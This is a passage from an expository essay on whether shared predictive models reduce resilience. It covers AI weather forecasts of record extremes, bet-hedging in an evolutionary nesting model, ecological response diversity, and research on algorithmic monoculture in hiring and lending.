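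Wessel and colleagues also corrected the physics runs using a standard statistical method, fitted by least squares to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction cut the share of records that exceeded every run to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models, although the AI models still gave more accurate probabilities for record heat. So even a simple fit to past errors made the physics-based forecast much better at predicting events beyond the historical record.

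At 5,778 weather stations, about half of the heat records were still hotter than any AI run predicted, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics runs. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and measuring against ERA5 instead of ECMWF's analysis gave mixed results.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic AI models, including WeatherNext 2, on forecasts for 2022 up to ten days ahead. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics runs at forecasting heat and cold records, and three did so for wind. Their lead on heat was even larger for temperatures more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record. But two days ahead, they led on such heat mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The physics runs predicted it about eight times as often as it occurred. It occurred in only 28 cases, and on those, three of the four AI models did worse than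 the physics runs. When deep cold occurred, all four did better than the physics runs.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models are still better on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the studies cover such events, and almost all of those test models that give a single forecast and were trained on squared error. The review left out preprints but noted that their findings conflict. It is reasonable to accept its conclusion for these older models without extending it to probabilistic ones, which now have the better track record on heat.

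For extremes that are rare but do appear in the training data, the review found AI models competitive. They are mostly better on temperature and tend to be worse on the peak intensity of storms. One study it describes estimated the value of forecasts of extreme heat, cold and wind to people deciding whether to protect themselves. HRES caught more of the extremes, which made it more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. ECMWF's AI model raised fewer false alarms, which made it more valuable where protection is expensive. The best model therefore depends on the user's costs, which a ranking by average error leaves out.

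### Removing the strongest storms from the data

The comparisons so far can't show why a model fails, because AI and physics-based models differ in many ways. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another without the samples that contained a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which were about a quarter of the data. A control version lost a random quarter instead but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

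The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed. Its forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 corresponds to a central pressure of about 970 or less in these data (lower pressure means a stronger cyclone). When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

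However, it scored as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms. An organisation that judged it by average error would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and its forecasts gave no warning either. The experiment is the clearest evidence here for Loi and van der Plas's first step, because the control version rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. But it tests only one fairly early model and one kind of extreme.

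Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that included strong cyclones from other oceans but none from the North Atlantic, or none from the western Pacific. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones had been left out. Training on severe storms outside the tropics, by contrast, had not helped, even though their central pressure can be just as low. Those storms get their energy from a different process, so a model can't learn from them how a tropical cyclone grows.

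Something similar may explain why some AI models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The rainfall was about twice the highest in the region's training data, yet according to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. ECMWF's *Newsletter #180* describes retrospective forecasts by an early probabilistic version of its AI model. From 12 April, a few days before the storm, the model's average forecast rainfall for Dubai was similar to that of the physics-based forecasts, but its earlier forecasts had less rain.

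An event that is unprecedented in one place can therefore have precedents in the training data of a model that covers the whole world. Data on recessions in other countries might help a lender's model in the same way. This complicates the case for variety, because pooling data would help each lender's model with rare events but also make the models more alike.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

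Several AI models forecast the path of a cyclone better than its strength. Sun and colleagues explain that the path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, so the models have plenty of examples to learn from. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, which beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall between 2020 and 2024, did worse than them on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

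*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones, scoring each model by the probability it assigned to the storm's actual location. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics runs on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data to score. In the 2021–2023 seasons, which were tested with different models, GenCast beat the physics runs on 68% of storms.

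FGN and GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds in 2025, while the physics runs were closer to ECMWF's analysis. Part of the error may come from the training data, ERA5, which underestimates winds in cyclones. ECMWF's analyses have stronger winds, but further training on them did not remove the error.

These tests include only cyclones that happened, so they don't show how often the models predict storms that never form. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark in which an American physics-based system predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI models did. Still, the 2025 results are strong evidence against the general claim that models trained on average loss fail at rare events. These models can be better at some aspects of a rare event and worse at others. Peak wind may matter more than the average score to someone deciding how strong to build a sea wall.

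### Surprises outside the data

Forecasters can sometimes create the missing cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for gray swans, which are events that people can foresee as plausible but that have not yet happened. One of their cases was Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada in 2022. Using a model with equations of physics at its core, they searched for small changes in the weather before Fiona that would have sent it into the American coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found a set of changes that produced a storm with a lower central pressure than Sandy's, while none of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close.

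Storms like this could serve as training data. But the method doesn't give their probability, which a forecaster would need to weight them correctly in an expected loss. It also works only for gray swans. All the weather evidence above is about gray swans too, since people already knew that temperatures could break records and cyclones could grow stronger. None of it shows how a model would perform on a kind of event that nobody had imagined.

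A social shock can change what the data mean, whereas a record heatwave obeys the same physical laws as every earlier one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British banks let many borrowers suspend their mortgage payments, so lenders could no longer interpret a missed payment as they had before. When the Bank of England surveyed UK banks in August 2020, about a third said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Older kinds of model needed recalibrating too, and about half of the banks said that the pandemic had made machine learning more important to their future operations.

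Banks could refit their models once they had data from the pandemic, but this takes time, and decisions made in the meantime are based on the old pattern. Weather services have a better safeguard because they can also run a physics-based model, which doesn't depend on past weather in the same way. Banks have no comparable equations for predicting how borrowers will behave. Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep both kinds of model running. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI forecasting needs the physics-based models too, since AI models generally rely on them for training data and starting conditions.

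## When does everyone making the individually best choice endanger the group?

A group could ruin itself if each member did what was best for themselves, even if everyone knew the true probability of every disaster. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) demonstrates this with animals that must choose where to nest.

### Valley or plateau

Each animal lives for one generation and chooses once whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. All the animals experience the same weather. With probability 0.75 it is sunny, and each valley nest produces three offspring while plateau nests produce none because of the heat. With probability 0.25 it rains and the valley floods, so valley nests produce none and each plateau nest produces three.

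An animal in the valley can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, and one on the plateau 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Any animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would choose the valley. But if they all do, the first rain wipes out the population. The chance of ten generations without rain is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

Now suppose that each animal nests in the valley with probability f, and that its offspring inherit the same f. In a large population, a share f of the animals will be in the valley, so the population multiplies by 3f in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. About three-quarters of generations are sunny in the long run, so the average logarithm of the multiplier approaches

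g(f) = 0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f))

This is highest where its derivative is zero:

0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), so f = 0.75

The population then multiplies by 2.25 when it is sunny and by 0.75 when it rains. Its long-run growth factor is 2.25^0.75 × 0.75^0.25, or about 1.71 per generation.

| Share in the valley | Multiplier in sun | Multiplier in rain | Expected multiplier | Long-run growth per generation |
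|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 (extinct) |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.85 |

The last two columns differ because growth compounds. A population's size after ten generations is the product of ten multipliers, so one bad generation shrinks everything the good ones built up, and a single zero wipes out the population. The geometric mean is the steady multiplier that would give the same product. In the bottom row, the animals have 1.05 offspring each on average, but the population shrinks by about 15% a generation.

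The arithmetic mean correctly gives the expected number of descendants. If all the animals choose the valley, that number is 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, per founder after ten generations, but each founder has a 94.4% chance of having no descendants by then and a 5.6% chance of having 59,049.

Brennan and Lo also simulated five types of animal, starting with ten of each. The type that always chose the valley had no rain for 13 generations and grew to 15.9 million, about 500 times as many as the type that chose it 75% of the time. In generation 14 it rained, and the all-valley type died out. By generation 25 there were 174 million of the 75% type and 7 million of the 90% type. These totals are partly due to luck. At its long-run rate, the 75% type would have reached only about 7 million. Each type also evidently had its own weather, since the 90% type shrank in generation 7 while the all-valley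 type tripled. But anyone who compared track records after 13 generations would have picked the all-valley type, because it had not yet had any rain.

### What the animals should minimise

A planner who wanted the largest expected population would also send every animal to the valley, because 2.25 is the highest number in its column. The animals' self-interest therefore doesn't fully explain the danger to the group. The planner's mistake, if it is one, is to let a small chance of an enormous population make up for a large chance of extinction.

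The 75% rule also minimises expected loss if each generation's loss is defined as minus the logarithm of the population's growth factor. Extinction is then an infinite loss, which no amount of growth can offset. The model therefore counts against using a loss function that ignores how one generation's result limits the next, not against minimising expected loss in general.

Investors call the same formula the Kelly criterion, a rule for making a portfolio grow as fast as possible in the long run. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, note that it is the best rule only for investors who value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. In biology, the formula applies without this assumption, because the type that grows fastest eventually outnumbers the others regardless of anyone's preferences.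 A society, however, has to decide how much growth to give up for safety, and the model doesn't specify the right amount.

It also matters whether results compound. A bank that reinvests its profits is like the animals, because a bad year leaves it with less to lend in the next. If it pays out its profits and starts each year with the same capital, its results add up instead of multiplying, and the ordinary average is a good guide as long as no single year can ruin it.

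### Common and independent weather

Suppose each nest had its own weather, with the same odds. In a large population, about three-quarters of the valley nests would then succeed in every generation, and an all-valley population would multiply by 2.25 each generation. A population that kept a quarter of its animals on the plateau would multiply by only 1.88, and after ten generations it would be about a sixth of the size of the all-valley population. Ten founders whose descendants always chose the valley would have a chance of less than two in a million of ever dying out, so keeping some animals on the plateau would slow growth and add almost no protection against extinction.

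An animal that chooses the valley has a 75% chance of three offspring in either case, so its own prospects don't show whether that choice is safe or fatal for the population. The danger comes from a shock that hits every animal in the valley at once.

A shock may hit all or only part of a population, and spreading out makes it less likely to hit everyone at once. If the animals lived in ten regions with unrelated weather, the chance of rain in all ten at once would be about one in a million per generation. They could then all nest in valleys, as long as the survivors' young spread out again. Similarly, lenders whose borrowers work in unrelated industries could use the same rule with less danger than lenders who all serve one town.

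A common shock must also be severe before mixing pays. Suppose that the wrong choice left an animal with one offspring instead of none. An all-valley population would then hold its size when it rained and triple when it was sunny, for long-run growth of 3^0.75, or 2.28. A population with a quarter of its animals on the plateau would manage only 2.20. Brennan and Lo give the general condition. If v and p are the numbers of offspring from a valley nest and a plateau nest, mixing is best only when both of these hold:

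E[v/p] > 1 and E[p/v] > 1

If the wrong choice leaves one offspring, the second average is 0.75 × ⅓ + 0.25 × 3 = 1, so mixing is just no longer worthwhile. Variety is therefore valuable when a shared shock hits the popular choice very hard and an alternative does much better. Moving to the plateau would protect nobody if the rain flooded it too.

### Bet-hedging and insurance in ecology

Biologists use the term bet-hedging for strategies that make reproductive success less variable, usually while lowering its average. For example, an annual plant's seeds might each produce three new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, with good years coming three times in four. If every seed sprouts, the first drought kills the line. If a share s stays dormant in the soil and always survives, the line multiplies by 3 − 2s in a good year and by s in a drought. It grows fastest in the long run when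 s is 37.5%, multiplying by about 1.44 per year. This is lower than the animals' 1.71 because dormant seeds only survive the bad year, while animals on the plateau triple in number.

In the nesting model, the population survives because each animal randomises. A population of 75 animals that always choose the valley and 25 that always choose the plateau would look just as varied, but it would soon die out if offspring copied their parents. The first sunny generation would end the plateau line, and the first rainy one would end the valley line. Under the 75% rule, the survivors of any weather produce young of both kinds. The biologists Cooper and Kaplan called this kind of randomising "adaptive coin-flipping".

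Having many species can also protect an ecosystem. Yachi and Loreau (1999) proposed the insurance hypothesis, that biodiversity stabilises an ecosystem because some species hold steady or do better when others decline. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut and Connolly, 2012) shows that a community's stability depends on how stable its populations are on average and how closely they fluctuate together.

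The number of species can matter surprisingly little. Suppose that n species each produce a yield with standard deviation σ, and that any two yields have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each species fluctuates with standard deviation σ, the average of ten unrelated species has a standard deviation of 0.32σ. With a thousand species and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is 0.71σ, the same as for two unrelated species. At that correlation, adding more species, or more firms, can't bring it below about 0.71σ.

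Ecologists therefore look for response diversity. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003) named it in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* and define it as the variety of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. Walker, Crépin and colleagues give coral reefs as an example in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. Sea urchins, small territorial fish and schools of larger fish that roam more widely all eat the algae on a reef. When a storm kills the animals that can't leave, the roaming fish keep the algae down.

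Activities that seem varied can also share the same risk. Walker and colleagues describe fishing communities where people sell and repair fishing gear as a second livelihood. This helps while catches vary, but if the fish disappear, so does the demand for gear. They make the same point about banks before the 2008 crisis, which each diversified but used similar risk models.

Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, looked for this problem among microbes in a Chinese river basin. They took 52 water samples from sites ranging from streams and reservoirs to sewers and treatment plants, and reconstructed 442 microbial genomes. They used the genes to identify which microbes could do the same jobs, such as processing carbon or nitrogen, and measured gene activity to see whether the activity of microbes with the same job rose and fell together.

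The sewers and treatment plants had the most microbes that could substitute for one another, but those microbes tended to respond in the same way. The natural waters had fewer substitutes, with more varied responses. A measure combining the number of substitutes with the variety of their responses predicted greenhouse gas concentrations and the stability of dissolved organic matter, but neither factor did so alone. Sewers differ from streams in many other ways, though, so the study can't establish that varied responses caused the stability.

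### When toughness matters more than variety

The evidence for response diversity comes mostly from environments that fluctuate constantly. A Black Swan is more like a single disturbance, and the findings for those are less favourable to Loi and van der Plas. Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2026), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, simulated 14,175 communities of ten species each. They lowered the temperature from 22°C to 15°C for 50 time steps, raised it again, and measured how far each community's total biomass departed from that of an undisturbed copy. They also analysed 134 real experiments in which researchers had disturbed a community once and tracked what happened.

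The average harm across species consistently predicted how stable the community was. Variation in how species responded was related to stability only in simulations without competition between species. Kunze and colleagues explain that a one-off disturbance harms most species, so the most stable communities are those where every species resists it well or recovers quickly.

This fits the nesting model's condition that variety helps only if somebody does well in the shock. If a recession hurts every kind of lender, it may be better to make all of them sturdier than to make them different. But Kunze and colleagues measured how closely a community stayed to its undisturbed state, and counted a rise in biomass as a departure just like a fall. Their result is therefore evidence about recovery, and doesn't show whether variety helps a society come out of a shock *better* than it went in, which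 is what interests Loi and van der Plas most.

### An experiment on people

If common shocks shaped human behaviour over many generations, people might still randomise when they have no reason to. A well-known example is probability matching, in which many people asked to predict repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time guess heads about 70% of the time. They are then right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, but would be right in 70% if they guessed heads every time.

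*To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) tested the evolutionary explanation on 82 volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each volunteer guessed 200 times whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two came up 70% of the time, at random, and the volunteers weren't told the odds. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, each worth five cents. A wrong guess earned some volunteers nothing and others one virtual dollar.

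Anyone who wants to earn as much as possible should settle on the more common picture in both versions. The nesting model gives a different answer for each. When a wrong choice yields nothing, the fastest-growing type picks the more common option 70% of the time. When a wrong choice yields half as much as a right one, the fastest-growing type always picks the more common option, because mixing requires a sum above 1 and here it is only 0.95 (0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 2).

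The researchers excluded seven people who failed a simple attention check, and discarded everyone's first 50 guesses as practice. The remaining volunteers did randomise more when a wrong guess earned nothing, as predicted (p = 0.022, one-sided test). The difference is more impressive than the p-value suggests, because careless guessing cost these volunteers twice as much as it cost the others, which should ordinarily have made them randomise less.

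The results still matched the model only loosely. The median volunteer made 129 correct guesses, compared with an expected 140 for always choosing the more common picture and 116 for exact matching. People may instead randomise because they are looking for patterns. In the survey afterwards, 44% said they had found one, though none existed, and these people randomised more, as did people who had taken classes in probability. The difference between the two versions of the game appeared only among volunteers who said they had used a strategy. With 75 people and about $20 each at stake, the experiment gives the evolutionary account some support, but we can't infer from it how a credit committee behaves.

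The experiment illustrates how an organisation can lose variety in its mistakes when software takes over such guesses. If all 75 volunteers had watched the same sequence of pictures and let software always choose the more common one, the typical score would have risen from 129 to about 140, but all 75 would have been wrong on the same 60 pictures.

### What institutions can do that the animals cannot

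Brennan and Lo call their animals "mindless" because the animals' choices are unrelated to the weather and to what other animals do. Organisations, unlike these animals, can forecast. Brennan and Lo also extend their model to animals whose choices are correlated with the results, and they treat this correlation as a primitive form of intelligence. They find that animals with perfect foresight take over if foresight has no drawbacks, but that the winning types have imperfect foresight when it does.

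Imperfect foresight reduces the need for variety but doesn't remove it. Suppose every animal receives the same forecast, which is right 90% of the time in any weather. An animal that follows it can expect 2.7 offspring, but if they all follow it, the first wrong forecast wipes them out, and their chance of lasting ten generations is only 35%. Long-run growth is highest, at a factor of about 2.17 per generation, when a fixed 10% of them do the opposite of what the forecast recommends.

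If each animal instead follows its own forecast, equally accurate but wrong at different times from the others, 90% of them will be right in each generation, and the population grows by a steady factor of 2.7 per generation. Even if the separate forecasts were right only 80% of the time, the factor would be 2.4, which is still higher than with the more accurate forecast that they all share. Real forecasters are never fully independent, but the example shows that sharing errors can reduce growth more than a moderate loss of accuracy does.

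Organisations can also save. Walker and colleagues count granaries, reservoirs and bank deposits as ways of responding to a shock because they move resources from good times to bad. A bank's capital works like the plant's dormant seeds because it protects the bank in a bad year but earns less than lending would in a good one.

Insurance is less helpful against a shock that hits everyone at once. It moves money from people who escaped harm to people who didn't, so it suits independent risks, where enough people escape to pay for the rest. If a flood hits a valley where everyone lives, nobody has money to cover the losses unless the insurer has reserves or customers elsewhere. Insurance against a common shock therefore depends on someone having already built up savings or on customers facing different risks.

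Perhaps the largest difference is that organisations can copy one another. In the nesting model, a population with only 1% of its animals on the plateau shrinks by about 6% a generation in the long run, because so few are left after each rain to rebuild it. A society can rebuild faster because, if one lender in a hundred comes through a crisis well, others can adopt its methods or hire its staff, and new firms can adopt its rules. A small minority of unusual firms might then be enough for a recovery, as long as the losses haven't destroyed the money and skills it requires.

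However, copying does harm before the shock. After 13 sunny generations, any animal that could imitate its most successful neighbours would have moved to the valley. Walker and colleagues warn that a response which adds variety locally can reduce it across the whole system when everyone copies it. Variety also falls among firms that follow fixed rules and close when they fail, as it does among animals that always make their parents' choice. Unless new firms bring different rules, a long calm period leaves only the rules that work in calm conditions.

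The animals need no reward for nesting on the plateau, since chance sends a quarter of them there in every generation. But firms choose their positions, and nobody pays a lender in good years for being prepared for a bad one. A manager whose strategy loses money three years in four will probably lose the job before the bad year comes.

A market does offer one compensation for making the less common choice, which is scarcity. In a population with 99% of its animals in the valley, an animal on the plateau can expect only 0.75 offspring, but when it rains, its young are among the very few in the next generation. Its *share* of that generation, averaged over sun and rain, is 25 times that of the average animal. If a quarter of the animals live on the plateau, an animal's expected share is the same in both places. A lender that still has money after a crash can likewise win customers from those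 that failed and charge them more. If that prospect were worth enough, firms would take different risks from one another without any help. But the lender has to stay in business until the crash comes, which requires backers who will accept years of poor results without knowing when the gain will come.

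## Can a shared model help each user and still harm them as a group?

The animals that all nested in the valley did well until rain flooded their nests. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms can lose by sharing a model even without a shock like this. A more accurate hiring algorithm can be the best choice for each firm and still leave all of them with worse employees than if they had not shared it.

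### Two firms and one algorithm

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

In the paper's illustration, one of two firms ranks candidate B first, while the algorithm ranks A first and C second. If that firm uses its own ranking and the other uses the algorithm's, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm's ranking, they hire A and C.

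To see what this does to quality, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. One standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it has in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.2 for the algorithm, a firm's own list has the best candidate at the top 57% of the time and the algorithm's list 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

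| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, but the average quality of their hires then falls from 62.1 to 61.9. The best candidate ends up without a job 12.4% of the time when the firms share the algorithm, compared with 11.6% when they judge separately. This is because a second, independent judgment can catch a candidate the first one missed, while firms that share an algorithm hire from the same list, with the same mistakes.

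Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver. They prove that, under two conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, some algorithm more accurate than that judgement will have this effect. First, when two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the top candidate, the top name on a list must still be better on average than the second name. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate list.

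The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own judgement. Either way, the firm does worse than if neither firm had the algorithm, because its rival now chooses more accurately. Both firms are therefore worse off when both use it. Making the algorithm slightly better gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, but doesn't make up for the loss.

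The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates whose values lie between 0 and 1, the average hire is worth about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the loss is about 4%. An accurate enough algorithm makes everyone better off. The paper's conditions also don't always hold. Under one common model of rankings, a firm that hires second does exactly as well with its rival's list as with an equally accurate list of its own, and in one simulation with 15 candidates it did better with its rival's.

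### When many separate judges find the best people

With many firms, the advantage of separate judgement can be much larger. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, analyse a market with fewer jobs than applicants. Each applicant has a true value, which firms see with random noise added. In a monoculture every firm sees the same noisy score, while in a polyculture each firm's score has its own noise. A firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

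In a polyculture, an applicant gets a job if her highest score from any firm is above the cutoff. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any one firm's score has a 25% chance of putting Bob ahead. Suppose also that the noise is uniform, so errors have a fixed maximum size. If ten firms score them both independently, Bob's highest score beats Alice's only about 1% of the time. This is because each of them probably gets at least one score with close to the largest possible error in their favour, so Alice's higher true value usually puts her ahead. As the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, even though the firms share no information. If all the firms use a single shared score, adding more firms doesn't remove the errors.

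This requires noise with a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that the result reverses when the tail is heavy. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x, and one applicant is worth 1 and another 0. With a cutoff of 10, the better applicant passes with probability 1/9 and the other with probability 1/10. With a cutoff of 1,000, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 1/999 and 1/1,000. More firms mean more chances of a large overestimate, so the cutoff has to rise to keep the number of hires the same. In the limit, everyone has the same chance of a job regardless of ability.

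Loi and van der Plas's argument relies on people being wrong in different ways, but these two results show that the size of their mistakes matters too. Many judges can together choose very well if their errors are moderate, but if their errors are very large, the market selects applicants at random. Random selection gives an unusual applicant the same chance as everyone else, but a shared model with some skill would choose better people.

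### The case for monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends the shared model. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem that helped to start the worry.

Hedden and Raghavan begin with the fear that a monoculture will shut the same people out everywhere, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel and others call systemic exclusion. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. A firm that can't hire its first choice takes the next person on the list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all.

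This also weakens the earlier example of ten lenders who each approve an unusual applicant with a probability of 30%. Because the lenders judged independently, the applicant had a 97% chance of getting a loan from at least one of them. But if they treat everyone that way, they need enough money to lend to 97% of applicants. If they can lend to only 30%, each lender can approve only about 3.5%, and the average applicant's chance is 30% with or without a shared model. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed capacity is only a first approximation for lending. It may be a poor one for new ventures, since an investor who finds nothing attractive can keep the money.

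Whether firms share an algorithm can still affect who gets left out. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, but not always the same group, a monoculture is certain to exclude one of them, while a polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, only a polyculture can exclude a whole group, because an applicant whom every firm ranks second may get no offer. Applicants also gain something from a shared score. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job in a monoculture is hired by the firm they like best, and applying to more firms, which richer applicants can more easily afford, brings no advantage.

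Hedden and Raghavan then argue that the theory overstates the benefits of polyculture by assuming that separate judges make independent errors. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The more alike the judges' errors already are, the less society loses by replacing many judges with one.

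### How much can firms lose by choosing freely?

A firm can also profit by collecting useful information that its competitors' shared algorithm ignores, because it can then hire good people they overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan therefore expect competition to limit the harm. They cite *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), which proves that when no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as those hired under the best combination of sources.

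The argument compares the firms' actual hires with their ideal hires, the ones they would make under that best combination. Earlier firms may already have taken some of the ideal hires. If those people account for at least half of the ideal total, the actual hires are worth at least half of it too. Otherwise, people who are still free when their firm's turn comes account for at least half. Each firm could, on average, get at least its share of that value by switching to the source it would use in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much on average.

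Losing half is still a large loss, and the paper constructs a case that comes close to it. Many firms hire from a huge pool in which only two people are worth anything, and those two are almost equally good. One shared list always ranks the better of the two first and everyone else in random order. Another ranks both near the top, in random order. Every firm prefers the first list because it is sure to have the best person at the top, so one firm hires her and the others almost certainly hire people worth nothing. If all the firms had used the second list, they would have hired both.

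The bound also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a biased source can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the guarantee weakens from a factor of two to a factor of five, and if the bias has no limit, the loss can grow with the number of firms. The bound also requires every hire to be worth at least zero, so it doesn't cover choices that can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when bad hires cost more than they produce, sharing an algorithm can turn a collective gain into a loss. Bad loans lose money too, and the toy bank loses $700 on every default.

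The bound has a further limitation that matters for Loi and van der Plas. It compares the market's result with the best that firms could achieve using the sources still available. If every firm had dismissed its recruiters and only one algorithm remained, the actual result would equal the best possible one, and the measured loss would be zero. The bound is therefore reassuring about a market where firms can still use independent judgement, but it does not measure the harm of losing that option.

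### Combining the models

The most important part of the defence is the ensemble, a single model that combines the outputs of several. Ten firms that each use a different model could instead all use the average of the ten scores. This would be a monoculture, but it would use the information from all ten models.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each score was the candidate's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms hired one person each in random order. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates could choose among offers. They ran each version 1,000 times with various numbers of firms and compared the average value of the people hired. The ensemble always had the highest average, the polyculture's was slightly lower, and an ordinary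 shared model's was somewhat lower still.

Averaging explains most of this. Hiring by one such score gives about 89% of the improvement over random hiring that perfect information would. Averaging ten independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to about 0.16, which raises the figure to 99%. Separate firms have the same ten scores between them, but each decides using only one.

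Hedden and Raghavan admit that it is less clear whether anyone could build such an ensemble. To combine the judgement of recruiters at a hundred firms, someone would have to keep asking all of them, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. Once firms can get the average, each also has less reason to pay its own recruiters for the separate judgement that goes into it.

### Learning only from what you try

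So far, the firms have judged candidates without learning from the results. A firm that does learn has to choose between exploration and exploitation. Computer scientists study this choice with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays.

The upper-confidence-bound rule strikes a balance by choosing the option that could plausibly be best. In a standard version, the player picks the option with the highest value of

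average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of times the player has tried that option. Suppose one option has succeeded 60 times in 100 and another twice in 4. The first gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and the second 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the player tries the second again. If it keeps disappointing, its bonus shrinks and the player moves on.

A shared model could follow this rule and explore a great deal. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that its users would accept this, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse to inform later buyers. So they ask what happens when all users are greedy, always choosing the option with the best record.

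Suppose a new kind of loan succeeds 80% of the time and an old kind 70%, but in the first five trials of each, the new kind succeeds twice and the old kind four times. Greedy lenders who share their records will choose the old kind. Its recorded success rate will settle near 70% and almost certainly never fall below the new kind's 40%, so nobody will try the new kind again.

Hedden and Raghavan compare one group that shares all its results with several groups that share only the first few trials and then learn separately. They prove that over a long enough period, the single group is more likely to leave society unable to identify the better option. Suppose the starting data give any one group a 30% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. The chance that five separate groups all do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If one group settles on the better option and another on the worse, anyone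 who looks at all the records will have plenty of evidence about both.

Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. It supports Loi and van der Plas's claim that prediction can reduce discovery, and it doesn't assume that people are wiser than models. But separate groups help only if somebody eventually compares their records. Otherwise, the groups that settled on the worse option would stay with it. And if the groups share starting data as misleading as in the loan example, they will probably all get stuck on the worse option.

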